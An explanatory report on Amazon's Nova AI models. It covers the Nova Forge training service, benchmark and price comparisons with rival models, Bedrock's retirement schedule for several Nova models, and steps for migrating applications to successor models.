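Customers could already fine-tune a finished Nova model, but AWS argued in *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* that fine-tuning comes too late. By then the model has formed its general knowledge, and the customer's examples are added on top of it. A few thousand examples may teach a model a company's house style but are unlikely to teach it medicinal chemistry.

A customer could train the model much more heavily on its own material, but that creates another problem, called catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the same parameters that hold the model's existing skills, so if every example is about chemistry, the model can get worse at following instructions or reasoning about other subjects. The standard remedy is to mix in some data like that used in the original training. Amazon pointed out that companies adapting open-weight models usually can't do this, because the developers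 publish the weights but not the data. Training a model from scratch avoids the problem but is extremely expensive.

Forge gives customers unfinished versions of Nova and data to go with them. Amazon calls this "open training". The steps, as outlined in AWS News' *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) and in Amazon's October overview, are these:

1. The customer chooses a checkpoint, a copy of a Nova model that Amazon saved during its development. Checkpoints are available from after pretraining, from the middle of training and from after post-training.
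2. The customer blends its own data with datasets that Amazon has put together for Nova.
3. Training continues on the mixture in SageMaker AI, AWS's service for building models. The customer's data adds knowledge of its field while Amazon's data keeps the general skills in place.
4. The customer can add reinforcement learning. It writes a reward function, a program that scores the model's attempts, and can run it in its own systems. A drug company could, for instance, connect a simulator that scores each molecule the model proposes. Amazon also supplies simulated environments, which it calls "gyms", for practice.
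5. The customer sets the rules for safety and content moderation, then imports the result into Bedrock as a private model.

Amazon's name for such a model is a "Novella".

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a finished model on only the customer's examples, whereas Forge lets customers resume training before the model is finished and mixes general material with their specialist data throughout. A checkpoint from just after pretraining can't yet follow instructions reliably, so a customer who starts there must also pay for the remaining training stages. The method suits companies with a lot of unusual data. Axios named Booking.com, the software company Cosine AI and the drug developer Nimbus Therapeutics among the first users.

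Customers did this "open training" inside AWS and ran the resulting models there, so Nova was not an open-weight family. The full slogan, "build your own frontier models", was also an overstatement. A Novella can contain far more information than Nova about one company's business, but its general ability comes from Nova, which by Peter DeSantis's own account was not at the frontier for the hardest work.

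AWS made Forge for adapting Nova models, but customers can now also use it to adapt Ergo and open-weight models. The Forge team has written recipes for fine-tuning Ergo on software engineering.

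## How did the Nova models compare with their rivals?

The first Nova models were good for their price, but Amazon's most capable models stayed behind the best from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nova 2 narrowed the gap in December 2025, but it looked weaker once independent testers moved to harder tasks. By then Amazon had also raised its prices.

Amazon's scores for its own models look accurate where others have checked them. Nova looks stronger in Amazon's comparisons than in independent rankings, mainly because of the tests and rivals Amazon chose.

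### The first models, December 2024

In its technical report on the first generation, Amazon set Nova Pro beside the leading general-purpose models of the time.

| Score in %, December 2024 | Nova Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.9 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 |
| GPQA | 46.9 | 58.0 | 48.4 | 55.1 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 86.5 |
| BFCL | 68.4 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 59.8 |

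MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law and physics. GPQA consists of science questions that experts wrote to be hard even for people with a search engine. The MATH problems come from mathematics competitions. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model picks the right software tool and fills in the right values, as a booking assistant has to.

Nova Pro was about level with GPT-4o. It was well behind Claude on science but ahead of both Claude and Gemini at calling tools. Gaps of a point or two mean little, since the margin of error on GPQA was almost five points either way. The test conditions also differed, as Gemini was given four worked examples before the MATH problems and Nova was given none.

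Amazon left OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, out of its comparison. That was defensible because o1-preview cost almost 19 times as much per token as Nova Pro.

Nova stood out for its low prices. The programmer Simon Willison collected the list prices the day after the launch. His *First impressions of the new Amazon Nova LLMs* (2024) put Nova Pro at $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, summarising 100,000 tokens of contracts in 2,000 tokens cost 8.6 cents. The same job cost 13.5 cents with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 27 cents with GPT-4o and 33 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nova Micro slightly undercut Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, until then the cheapest model from a large provider.

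These comparisons are approximate because, as Willison pointed out, developers split text into tokens differently. When Willison tried the models, Nova Pro wrote a working program for loading a spreadsheet into a database, but it stopped about nine pages into a long US defence budget document. Willison thought Nova competed mainly with Gemini. Amazon's claim of "industry-leading price performance" was reasonable for these models.

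### Premier, April 2025

When AWS released Premier, Amazon compared it with two versions of Claude and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

| Score in %, April 2025 | Nova Premier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 57.1 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.4 | 49.0 | 62.3 | 38.0 |
| OCRBench v2 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 47.9 | 53.4 |

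GPQA Diamond is a selection of about 200 GPQA questions, and AIME is an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real problems in the code of open-source software projects. OCRBench tests how well a model reads documents, charts and formulas.

Premier was the best of the four at reading documents and on a test of counting objects in pictures. It came last on science, and both Claude models beat it at fixing software.

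Amazon's comparison left out the strongest competing models. Premier was not a reasoning model, and Amazon compared it only with models in what it called the same "intelligence tier", with Claude 3.7's reasoning switched off. By that spring, reasoning models held the top places in an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* put OpenAI's o4-mini first, closely followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. In its Nova 2 report, Amazon later listed AIME 2025 scores of 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.3% for Premier, although the Gemini score may be for a later version than the one available in April.

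Amazon hadn't exaggerated Premier's own results. Artificial Analysis measured Premier at 56.9% on GPQA Diamond, almost exactly the score Amazon reported, and slightly above Amazon's reported score on AIME.

Premier's price was harder to justify. The model cost three to four times as much per token as Nova Pro and only a sixth less than Anthropic had charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in December, and Claude was better at science and software. Premier was faster, though, producing 63 tokens a second to Claude 3.5's 45.

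### Nova 2, December 2025

Nova 2 Pro could reason before answering, and this time Amazon compared it with the newest models from OpenAI and Google. For Anthropic, Amazon used Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

| Score in %, December 2025 | Nova 2 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 81.4 | 83.4 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
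| τ²-bench Telecom | 92.7 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 61.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 76.2 |

Nova 2 Pro beat all three rivals on τ²-bench Telecom, in which the model plays a phone company's support agent and uses the company's systems while talking to a simulated customer. Amazon took those figures from Artificial Analysis. Nova 2 Pro was also strong at following detailed instructions, but it was about 15 points behind at fixing software. Amazon's highlights include a software score of 70%, which the model reached with extra computing on each problem. Claude scored 82% with extra computing.

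Amazon counted the tests on which Nova 2 Pro equalled or beat each rival: 10 of 16 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 of 16 against GPT-5.1 and 8 of 18 against Gemini 3 Pro. The tally is correct but flattering. One of the eight wins over GPT-5.1 was by 0.2 points. Another, by 88.1% to 28.5%, was on ScreenSpot, in which a model has to locate a button or link in a screenshot. That gap probably has more to do with whether a developer trained its model to return screen coordinates than with how well the model understands pictures, since GPT-5.1 won by 76% to 63.5% on a test of university-level questions about images.

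The tally also excludes MCP Atlas, which tests how well a model chooses among many tools to complete a realistic task. Amazon published scores of 44.5% for GPT-5 and 54.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but none for Nova 2 Pro.

Nova 2 Lite compared better with models of its own size. It scored 79.6% on GPQA Diamond, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 (73%) and about three points behind GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It beat all three on the telecom test but scored only 53.6% on software, where Haiku and GPT-5 Mini both scored more than 70%.

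The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines about ten tests into one score. At launch, Nova 2 Pro scored 62 with medium reasoning and 42 with none, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Steps Forward*. The higher score was almost double Nova Premier's 32 but below the 73 of the leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis hadn't yet tested Nova 2 Pro at its highest reasoning setting, so the model may be able to score above 62. DeepLearning.AI disclosed that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

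### Images, video and speech

The best evidence on Canvas and Reel comes from blind tests that Amazon commissioned for their launch. An outside firm supplied the judges, but Amazon chose the prompts and the rival models.

| Share of comparisons, December 2024 | Amazon's model won | Rival won |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas and DALL-E 3, image quality | 54.5% | 39.1% |
| Canvas and Imagen 3, image quality | 48.2% | 46.5% |
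| Reel and Runway Gen-3 Alpha, video quality | 56.4% | 33.7% |
| Reel and Luma 1.6, video quality | 51.1% | 45.5% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Canvas clearly beat OpenAI's DALL-E 3, but with about 1,000 prompts, its lead over Google's Imagen 3 could easily be due to chance. Canvas also came first against the Flux and Stable Diffusion models, but Amazon published only automated scores for those comparisons. Reel's main strength was that people and backgrounds kept their shape from frame to frame. Judges preferred its consistency in 67% of comparisons with Runway and 75% with Luma.

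In a similar Amazon test a year later, judges preferred Nova 2 Omni's pictures to Canvas's 86% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Omni lost to OpenAI's GPT Image-1, with a win rate of 42%, and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, with 39%.

Nova 2 Sonic misheard 6.5% of words across seven languages, compared with 8.4% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and 15.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live. In tests of the masculine voices, listeners preferred Sonic to GPT-Realtime in Spanish (68%) and American English (54%), but not in Hindi (42%) or Portuguese (26%). Sonic took a median of 1.39 seconds to start speaking, longer than GPT-Realtime's 0.98 seconds.

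### Where Nova stood in 2026

Artificial Analysis made its index harder at the start of 2026. It dropped three tests, including AIME, that no longer separated the best models well, and added tasks closer to paid work. On the new version, GPT-5.2 led with 51, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Amazon's best model, Nova 2 Pro, scored 36, and Nova Premier scored 19. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model that companies could download, scored 42, higher than any Nova model.

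Nova 2 Pro scored 85% as high as Gemini 3 Pro on the old version of the tests and 75% as high on the harder new version. Neither model was new, and the easier tests had understated the difference between them.

The smaller models still performed respectably for their price. Design for Online's *Nova 2.0 Lite (high)* gives Nova 2 Lite a score of 34.5 on the Artificial Analysis index and ranks it 84th of 374 models for intelligence. Dataconomy's *Nova 2.0 Omni (medium)* reports that in April 2026 Omni scored 28, compared with a median of 20 for reasoning models at similar prices.

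Nova 2 Pro scores much lower on a later version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Pro Preview* estimates its score at 14 with medium reasoning, 13 with low and 10 with none. The scores are lower because Artificial Analysis had replaced more of the tests, not because the model got worse, so the 14 can't be compared with the earlier 36 or 62. It is fairer to compare Nova 2 Pro with other models on the same version. Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Pro Preview (Non-reasoning)* gives a median of 16 for non-reasoning models at similar prices, six points above Nova 2 Pro without reasoning.

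*Intelligence Benchmarking*, by Artificial Analysis, now lists the telecom test, on which Nova 2 Pro had one of its best results, as retired. Programming, one of Nova's weaker subjects, makes up a quarter of the current index, version 5.0.

### Were the models expensive for what they did?

Amazon repeated its claim of "industry-leading price-performance" for Nova 2, but The Next Web wrote in July 2026 that Amazon's systems had "proved expensive to run for the value they returned". The Next Web gave no source or figures.

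For customers, The Next Web's description fits Premier but not the first Micro, Lite and Pro. Those three were among the cheapest models of their quality, while Premier was outperformed on multi-step problems by the much cheaper Nova 2 Lite only seven months after its release.

Nova 2 is harder to judge against its rivals, partly because Amazon had raised its prices. The first Lite cost $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.24 per million output tokens. Nova 2 Lite cost $0.30 and $2.50, five times as much for input and about ten times as much for output. It was far better than the first Lite, but other developers' small models had improved too. Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Lite* rates its output price "expensive", at three times the median of $0.83 for comparable models. On the high reasoning setting, customers also waited about 20 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with a median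 of 9 seconds.

Nova 2 Pro cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output, which was below the median for input and level with it for output, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Pro Preview*. But it cost at least four times as much as Nova 2 Lite and scored only 1.5 points more on the early 2026 index. Lite was tested at its highest reasoning setting and Pro at medium, so Pro's real lead may have been larger, but most customers still had little reason to pay for Pro.

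List prices also don't show what a finished task costs, because models use different numbers of tokens for reasoning. Artificial Analysis calculates a cost per task for many models but lists none for Nova 2 Pro. The Next Web may instead have meant Amazon's own cost of running the models, which Amazon has not published.

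## When did each Nova model leave Bedrock?

AWS removed the first Nova Sonic on 14 September 2026, and Nova Canvas and Nova Reel on 30 September, the dates it had published in the spring. Nova Premier was scheduled for removal on the same day as Sonic and was almost certainly removed that month. Regular users of these models generally had six months' notice, the minimum under AWS's policy. By the autumn, AWS had not set an end date for any other Nova model.

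| Model | Launch | Legacy | End of life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | 3 December 2024 | – | None scheduled | – |
| Nova Lite | 3 December 2024 | – | None scheduled | – |
| Nova Pro | 3 December 2024 | – | None scheduled | – |
| Nova Canvas | 3 December 2024 | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 184 days |
| Nova Reel 1.0 | 3 December 2024 | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 184 days |
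| Nova Reel 1.1 | April 2025 | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 184 days |
| Nova Sonic | 8 April 2025 | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 185 days |
| Nova Premier | 30 April 2025 | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 (scheduled) | 185 days |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025 | – | None scheduled | – |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 2 December 2025 | – | None scheduled | – |
| Nova 2 Pro | Preview only, December 2025 | – | None published | – |
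| Nova 2 Omni | Preview only, December 2025 | – | None published | – |
| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | By spring 2026 | – | None scheduled | – |
| Nova 2.5 Sonic | By October 2026 | – | None known | – |

The Legacy and end-of-life dates are the ones AWS had published by May. AWS repeated them in the autumn for every retired model except Premier. The launch dates come from announcements made at the time, because those on AWS's model pages are unreliable. The *Nova Pro* page gives 5 December 2024, two days after AWS announced that the model was available. The page for the first Sonic gives March 2025, but Amazon introduced that model on 8 April.

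### From Active to end of life

Bedrock has three formal states: Active, Legacy and end of life. Some models also go through a phase called public extended access before the end. For models launched before 7 September 2026, which include all the retired Nova models, the procedure is as follows:

1. While a model is Active, its developer maintains it. Customers can call it, customise it if AWS supports that, and ask for higher usage limits.
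2. When the developer decides to retire the model, AWS moves it to Legacy and notifies customers at least six months before the end-of-life date. From then on, AWS turns away new customers and may cut off accounts that go 15 days without a request.
3. After at least three months in Legacy, the model enters public extended access, which lasts at least three more months. Active users keep their access, but the price may go up.
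4. On the end-of-life date or soon after, AWS removes the model.

The twelve months that AWS guarantees between launch and end of life include the Legacy period, so AWS can mark a model as Legacy as early as six months after launch. Premier was Active for ten and a half months. A company that adopted it in February 2026 could use it for about seven months, even though AWS kept its twelve-month guarantee.

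Customers who customised a model before it became Legacy can keep using their version during the Legacy period and set up new pay-per-token deployments of it. But AWS tells them to move to another model before the end-of-life date.

### What extended access costs

Each model's developer sets the price of extended access, and AWS tells customers to expect it to be higher. Customers learn of any planned increase when the model enters Legacy, at least three months before they have to pay it.

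According to *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*, an article by AWS staff reposted by HKU SPACE, customers who have negotiated private prices with the developer or already pay for reserved capacity keep their existing terms. AWS does not expect to approve requests for higher usage limits during this phase, so a customer whose traffic is growing may have to leave early even if it can afford the new price.

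Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became Legacy on 14 April 2026, entered extended access on 14 July and reached end of life on 14 October.

The Nova models apparently skipped extended access. AWS's table has a dash in the column for the extended access start date for each of them, and for a few models from other developers such as Writer and TwelveLabs. Most other models have a date or "To be announced". AWS doesn't define the dash, and its policy implies that every model with an end-of-life date after 1 February 2026 would enter extended access. But AWS had to announce the start date when it moved the models to Legacy, and it still listed none in May, only weeks before extended access could have begun. Nova customers therefore probably paid the normal price until the models reached end of life.

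### What an application receives after the end date

A retired model returns a ResourceNotFoundException with the message "This model version has reached the end of its life," according to AWS's *Nova Reel*. Models other than Nova can return the same exception. *How Amazon Bedrock Model Lifecycle Works*, a presentation by quiver (2025) to a Japanese AWS user group, showed it in response to a request to Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model.

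If a shop's website used Canvas to make product pictures and nobody had changed the code, that feature stopped working, but the rest of the site could keep running.

### The rules for newer models

For models launched on or after 7 September 2026, AWS no longer sets a twelve-month minimum that covers every model. Instead, a model's page may give a date before which AWS will not remove the model. The page also shows the notice period, which is six months for most models rather than 45 days.

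If Amazon had given 45 days' notice of Premier's retirement, customers would have learned of it on 31 July instead of 13 March. Forty-five days is very little time for a bank or hospital that has to test a replacement before using it.

The newer policy doesn't mention extended access. The restrictions on Legacy models are otherwise the same, including the one on inactive accounts. The dates are harder to follow because AWS adds each end-of-life date to the model's own page and no longer lists them all in one table. GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's retirement schedule and has no minimum period on Bedrock.

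Unlike Ergo, Nova 2.5 Sonic could come under either policy, since its exact launch date is unclear.

### Why Premier's page contradicts itself

In September, AWS's page for Premier listed the model's launch as 31 October 2025 and its end of life as 14 September 2026. The page also listed an end of life no sooner than 31 October 2026, which contradicts the September date. If the October date was a valid promise, AWS had scheduled the removal 47 days too early.

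The page belongs to the documentation for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud region for European customers, and includes a warning that details may vary by region. But a special European date doesn't explain the conflict. AWS had already given the same October launch date on its main site in April, and both versions of the page list Premier only in three US regions, so there was no European service to which a later date could apply.

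The launch date is almost certainly the mistake. AWS announced that Premier was generally available on 30 April 2025, six months before the October date on the page. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* also records that customers could send Premier requests in batches from 29 July 2025.

The other October date probably follows from this error. The European edition of AWS's *Nova Pro* lists an earliest end-of-life date exactly one year after the launch date, and so does Premier's page. AWS apparently added its twelve-month minimum to whatever launch date was on the page. With the correct launch date, the minimum ended on 30 April 2026, so the September removal came four and a half months after that and was within the rules.

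The mistake could still have misled customers, because anyone who read only the line about the earliest possible date would have expected Premier to work until at least the end of October. The source of the October launch date is unclear.

### Did the removals happen on time?

Canvas, both versions of Reel and the first Sonic were removed on schedule. In the autumn, AWS listed all of them as past end of life, with the same dates it had published by May. Some requests may have worked a little longer than these official dates, because AWS can remove a model "on, or soon after" its date.

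The evidence for Premier's removal is indirect. AWS's *Models at a glance*, which lists the models Bedrock offers, includes Canvas and Reel but not Premier or the first Sonic. This matches what Bedrock would have offered in the second half of September, after the first two removals and before the others. By the autumn, AWS had also taken Premier off its list of models awaiting removal.

Premier is also missing from AWS's list of removed models, though Sonic, which had the same dates, is on it. Premier's absence doesn't show that it is still available, because the list also omits Amazon's older Titan Image Generator G1 v2, which was due to be removed on 30 June, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, due to be removed on 19 June. AWS most likely removed Premier on or soon after 14 September and did not add it to the list.

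### How much notice did customers have?

The 184 or 185 days in the table are the time between the Legacy date and the end-of-life date. Customers who used a model regularly and saw AWS's notice on the first day had that full period, but some customers had less.

Occasional users could lose access long before September because of the inactivity rule. In May AWS wrote only that customers might lose access "if there is prolonged inactivity", but by the autumn the lifecycle page gave the limit as 15 days.

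Customers of Canvas and Reel in Tokyo and Ireland may have had less notice than those in the United States. An apparently early Chinese edition of AWS's lifecycle table lists the two models as Legacy only in Northern Virginia, and AWS's *Nova Canvas* describes that model as Legacy in "certain regions". Later editions of the table add Tokyo and Ireland with the same Legacy date of 30 March. If AWS backdated those entries, customers there had less than six months' notice, but at least four, because both regions were in the table by the end of May. Alternatively, the early table may have been incomplete.

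Notices could also miss a developer who had built something on Reel. AWS emails them to the account's main user and to its operations, security and billing contacts, according to HKU SPACE, and the developer might be none of these. AWS also shows notices in the Bedrock console and on a dashboard for service problems. The documentation's change log would not have helped either. AWS used it to announce Claude 3.7 Sonnet's move to Legacy in October 2025, but it has no entry for the Nova models in March 2026.

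Six months is typical for Bedrock, but customers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had eight, and those of Titan Text Large, an earlier Amazon model, had more than eight. Others had much less time. The autumn table shows Claude 3 Haiku becoming Legacy in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore on 10 October and ending on 13 November, 34 days later. AWS doesn't explain there how this fits with its six-month minimum.

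### The models with no end date

Micro, Lite, Pro, Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic were still Active in the autumn. If AWS gives the usual six months' notice, none of them can leave Bedrock before mid-April 2027. The twelve-month minimum doesn't make that date any later, because it runs only until December 2025 for the three older models and 2 December 2026 for the two Nova 2 models.

Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni have no dates because AWS never added them to Bedrock's regular list. AWS describes them in a separate guide, *Amazon Nova Documentation*. The lifecycle policy doesn't mention previews, so the few customers with access to these models could not count on twelve months of service or six months' notice.

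## What do customers of the retired models have to change?

Most Nova Premier customers can move to Nova 2 Lite, and customers of the first Nova Sonic can move to a newer Sonic. Both groups have to change their code, retest it and probably rewrite some of their prompts. Nova Canvas and Nova Reel customers need another company's model, because Amazon no longer has an image or video generator on general release.

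| Retired model | Closest Amazon model | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite | Much cheaper; customers have to switch its reasoning on |
| Nova Sonic | Nova 2 Sonic or Nova 2.5 Sonic | More languages and better tool calling |
| Nova Canvas | None on general release | No Amazon image generation or editing |
| Nova Reel 1.0 and 1.1 | None | No Amazon video generation |

### Replacing Premier

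AWS recommended Nova 2 Lite to Premier customers in a March 2026 guide, which HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted as *Migrate from Amazon Nova 1 to Amazon Nova 2 on Amazon Bedrock*. Nova 2 Lite accepts text, images and video, as Premier did, and has the same million-token context window. AWS advised testing it with extended thinking on. Extended thinking is off by default, so customers who change only the model name may get worse results than AWS's comparison with Premier suggests.

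Amazon's advice on Nova Pro is inconsistent. In its October overview, Amazon recommended Pro for complex work such as financial analysis and video reasoning, but in its March guide it told Pro customers to move to Nova 2 Lite. Pro's context window is also less than a third the size of Premier's, so Nova 2 Lite is the better model to try first.

Ergo can replace Premier only for text. It takes about as much input as Premier and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, five times Premier's limit. But it does not accept images, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, so it cannot process scanned contracts or video. On Ergo's download page, Amazon lists English as the model's only language. Ergo may suit a company that used Premier to write software or analyse English documents. That company would already have had to leave Premier in September, though, so switching to Ergo would be its second migration.

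Customers can also choose another developer's model on Bedrock, but they should check how long AWS will offer it. A company that moved from Premier to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in August learned on 8 October that it would have to move again by April 2027. AWS gave TwelveLabs' Pegasus, which answers questions about video, Legacy status eight days after Premier's scheduled end.

### Replacing Sonic, Canvas and Reel

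Moving from the first Sonic to Nova 2.5 Sonic is fairly simple. Callers can still interrupt the model, and Amazon says it keeps the first Sonic's expressive voices. Customers should check that the new model is available where they need it, since the first Sonic ran in Northern Virginia, Stockholm and Tokyo.

Canvas customers cannot go back to Amazon's older image model, Titan Image Generator G1 v2, because AWS had scheduled it to end in June. Nova 2 Omni also makes images, but Amazon offered it only as a preview. Amazon has no comparable preview for video.

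eWeek pointed customers to the other developers on Bedrock. In 2025 these included Stability AI for images and Luma AI for video, and neither company appears in AWS's autumn tables of models that are due to end or have ended. But the same prompt produces a different-looking picture on a different model, which is a problem for a shop that wants all its product photos to match. Developers also have to replace Canvas's editing functions, such as background removal, and its built-in controls for watermarking and content moderation.

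AWS offers customers unlimited financial cover against intellectual property claims over the output of generally available Nova models. An advertiser that switches to another company's image generator also needs to check what protection that company offers.

### How to move an application

For a text application, the work usually goes in this order:

1. Find every call to the old model. Developers search their code and settings for its ID. Premier had two, "amazon.nova-premier-v1:0" and the same ID with "us." in front, and each version of Reel had its own. Usage logs help to find programs that run only occasionally, such as a quarterly report. In June AWS (2026) released a tool that scans code for AI models, suggests Bedrock equivalents and writes the code changes. However, AWS designed it for companies coming to Bedrock from other providers, so it may be less useful for moving from one Nova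 model to another.
2. Choose a successor. eWeek's list of things to compare includes quality, speed, context limits, types of input, location, security and cost.
3. Change the ID. AWS kept the request format the same between Nova generations, so a simple application may need no other change to its code. Its owner also has to request access to the new model in each region and, for heavy use, ask for higher limits before sending it traffic. AWS tells customers in the United States to use "us.amazon.nova-2-lite-v1:0" and others to use the version that starts with "global." The global version can process requests anywhere in the world, so companies that must keep data in Europe or Japan should use the regional version.
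4. Rewrite the prompts. Developers often adjust a prompt over months to get the results they want from one model, and some of those adjustments don't carry over. AWS has a tool that rewrites prompts for a new model. Developers can also use DSPy, a programming framework that tries out different prompts on a company's own examples. AWS News' *Improve Amazon Nova migration performance with data-aware prompt optimization* (2025) reports that summarisation accuracy rose from 77.75% to 87.75% in a migration to the first Nova models that used these methods.
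5. Test the new model on real requests. Software can check answers that are simply right or wrong, such as an invoice total. For tone or helpfulness, AWS suggests using another AI model as a judge, with people reviewing high-stakes work. It is best to collect the old model's answers before the shutdown, because afterwards a customer can compare only with answers it has saved.
6. Move the traffic gradually. In shadow testing, the application sends a copy of each request to the new model, but users still get the old model's answer. If that goes well, a small share of users gets the new model's answers, and then everyone does.

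Developers normally keep the old model available in case the new one fails. With a Legacy model, they can lose that backup under the 15-day inactivity rule, as Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* points out. Customers therefore need to keep sending the old model a few requests until they are sure of the new one. After the old model's end-of-life date, they cannot go back to it.

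### Why a model with better scores can break an application

A new model can score higher than its predecessor and still fail at tasks the old one handled. Suppose an insurer tests two models on 1,000 letters, and the old one handles 900 correctly and the new one 930. The new model may have handled 60 letters that the old one got wrong, but failed on 30 that the old one got right. If those 30 are all cancellation requests, the insurer has a serious problem.

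Applications also depend on details that benchmarks rarely measure. A program may look for the single word "APPROVED" and fail when the new model writes "Approved, subject to a signature", even though a person might prefer the second answer. AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* compares prompts to the logic of a traditional program, but without fixed rules for inputs and outputs. It warns that prompts are sensitive to formatting and hard to test by the usual methods.

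Turning on extended thinking in Nova 2 Lite can cause three more problems:

- The model returns a hidden reasoning section before its answer. Code that reads only the first part of the response, as AWS's own basic example does, will not find the answer there.
- At the high setting, the model rejects any request that limits the length of the reply or adjusts its randomness. Many applications include those settings in every request.
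- A request can take up to 60 minutes, but AWS's Python software stops waiting after 60 seconds unless the developer changes the limit.

So the feature that improves the model's answers can also stop a working program.

The programmer Adam Bien found similar differences in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* (2026), when he ran a podcast transcript through the same software with Ergo and then with Claude Opus 5.5. The prompt included an example summary with short topics, one per line. Claude followed the example, but Ergo wrote longer descriptions with anecdotes. Claude also asked whether to leave out a personal topic about the guest, while Ergo included it without asking. Bien ran each model only once, so the differences might not appear every time, but a company would still want to find differences like these before its customers do.

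### Fine-tuned models and reserved capacity

Customers who fine-tuned a retired model cannot transfer that work to its successor. Fine-tuning changes one model's parameters, and those changes don't fit another model. These customers have to fine-tune the new model and repeat their tests.

The training examples are still useful, although some may need editing if they taught the old model's style or format. Customers can fine-tune Nova 2 Lite on Bedrock or in SageMaker, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). SageMaker also offers full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price page lists the same pay-per-token price for customised and ordinary Nova models, so the extra cost is mainly for training and testing.

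AWS blocks new fine-tuning jobs on Legacy models. For example, if a bank had customised a model that became Legacy in March, it could not retrain that version to cover a new type of account introduced in April. The bank could keep using the customised version until September, but would have to explain the new account in its prompts.

Existing capacity reservations continue during the Legacy period, but customers cannot make new ones. A customer whose reservation ran out in June might have had to spend the last few months on pay-per-token access, with no guaranteed capacity. Customers also need capacity for the new model while they are still paying for the old one. AWS reminds them to delete any capacity they reserved for testing, because the charges continue until they do.

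### Models distilled from Premier

Customers who had distilled Premier into Nova Micro, Lite or Pro did not have to replace those distilled models in September, but updating them is now harder. If a company wants its customised Micro to handle a new kind of question, it can no longer use Premier to generate sample answers. It can reuse any answers it saved earlier, but they won't cover the new questions. Amazon now recommends Nova Pro as the teacher model, which could work for customers updating Micro or Lite. Customers who distilled Premier into Pro have no stronger Nova model among the teachers Amazon recommends.

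Amazon does not mention the stronger Nova 2 Lite as a teacher model for distillation. A customer could collect Nova 2 Lite's answers and use them for ordinary fine-tuning, but would have to do more of the work itself. Nova Forge also offers a form of distillation, in which a larger model generates the training data.

### Forge customers

Forge customers did not have to change anything in September unless their applications also used a retired model. Their risk is longer-term, because a custom model does not improve when Amazon releases a better Nova. To benefit, the customer has to repeat the training on the new version, which is possible only if Amazon makes one.

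Forge customers could try Nova 2 Pro and Omni early, but neither model has joined Amazon's regular line-up. eWeek reported that the July job cuts affected roles connected with customising models. A company planning several years of work on Forge should ask AWS how long it will support the Nova version it is using.

Forge customers can switch to Ergo for text, but they would have to train and test again. They own the most important materials for this: their data, tests and the programs that score the model's attempts. Customers who leave AWS would, however, lose Amazon's general training data.

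### What a month's use costs

The monthly bills below are for a company that sends in 100 million tokens and gets back 20 million.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Input cost | Output cost | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | $2.50 | $12.50 | $250 | $250 | $500 |
| Nova 2 Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $30 | $50 | $80 |
| Ergo | $1.00 | $3.00 | $100 | $60 | $160 |

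At these prices, a customer saves 84% by moving from Premier to Nova 2 Lite and 68% by moving to Ergo. Many former Premier customers will pay slightly more for Nova 2 Lite, however, because AWS offered Premier only in the United States and tells customers there to use the US version of Nova 2 Lite's ID. TokenCalc lists that version at $0.33 for input and $2.75 for output, which raises the total from $80 to $88.

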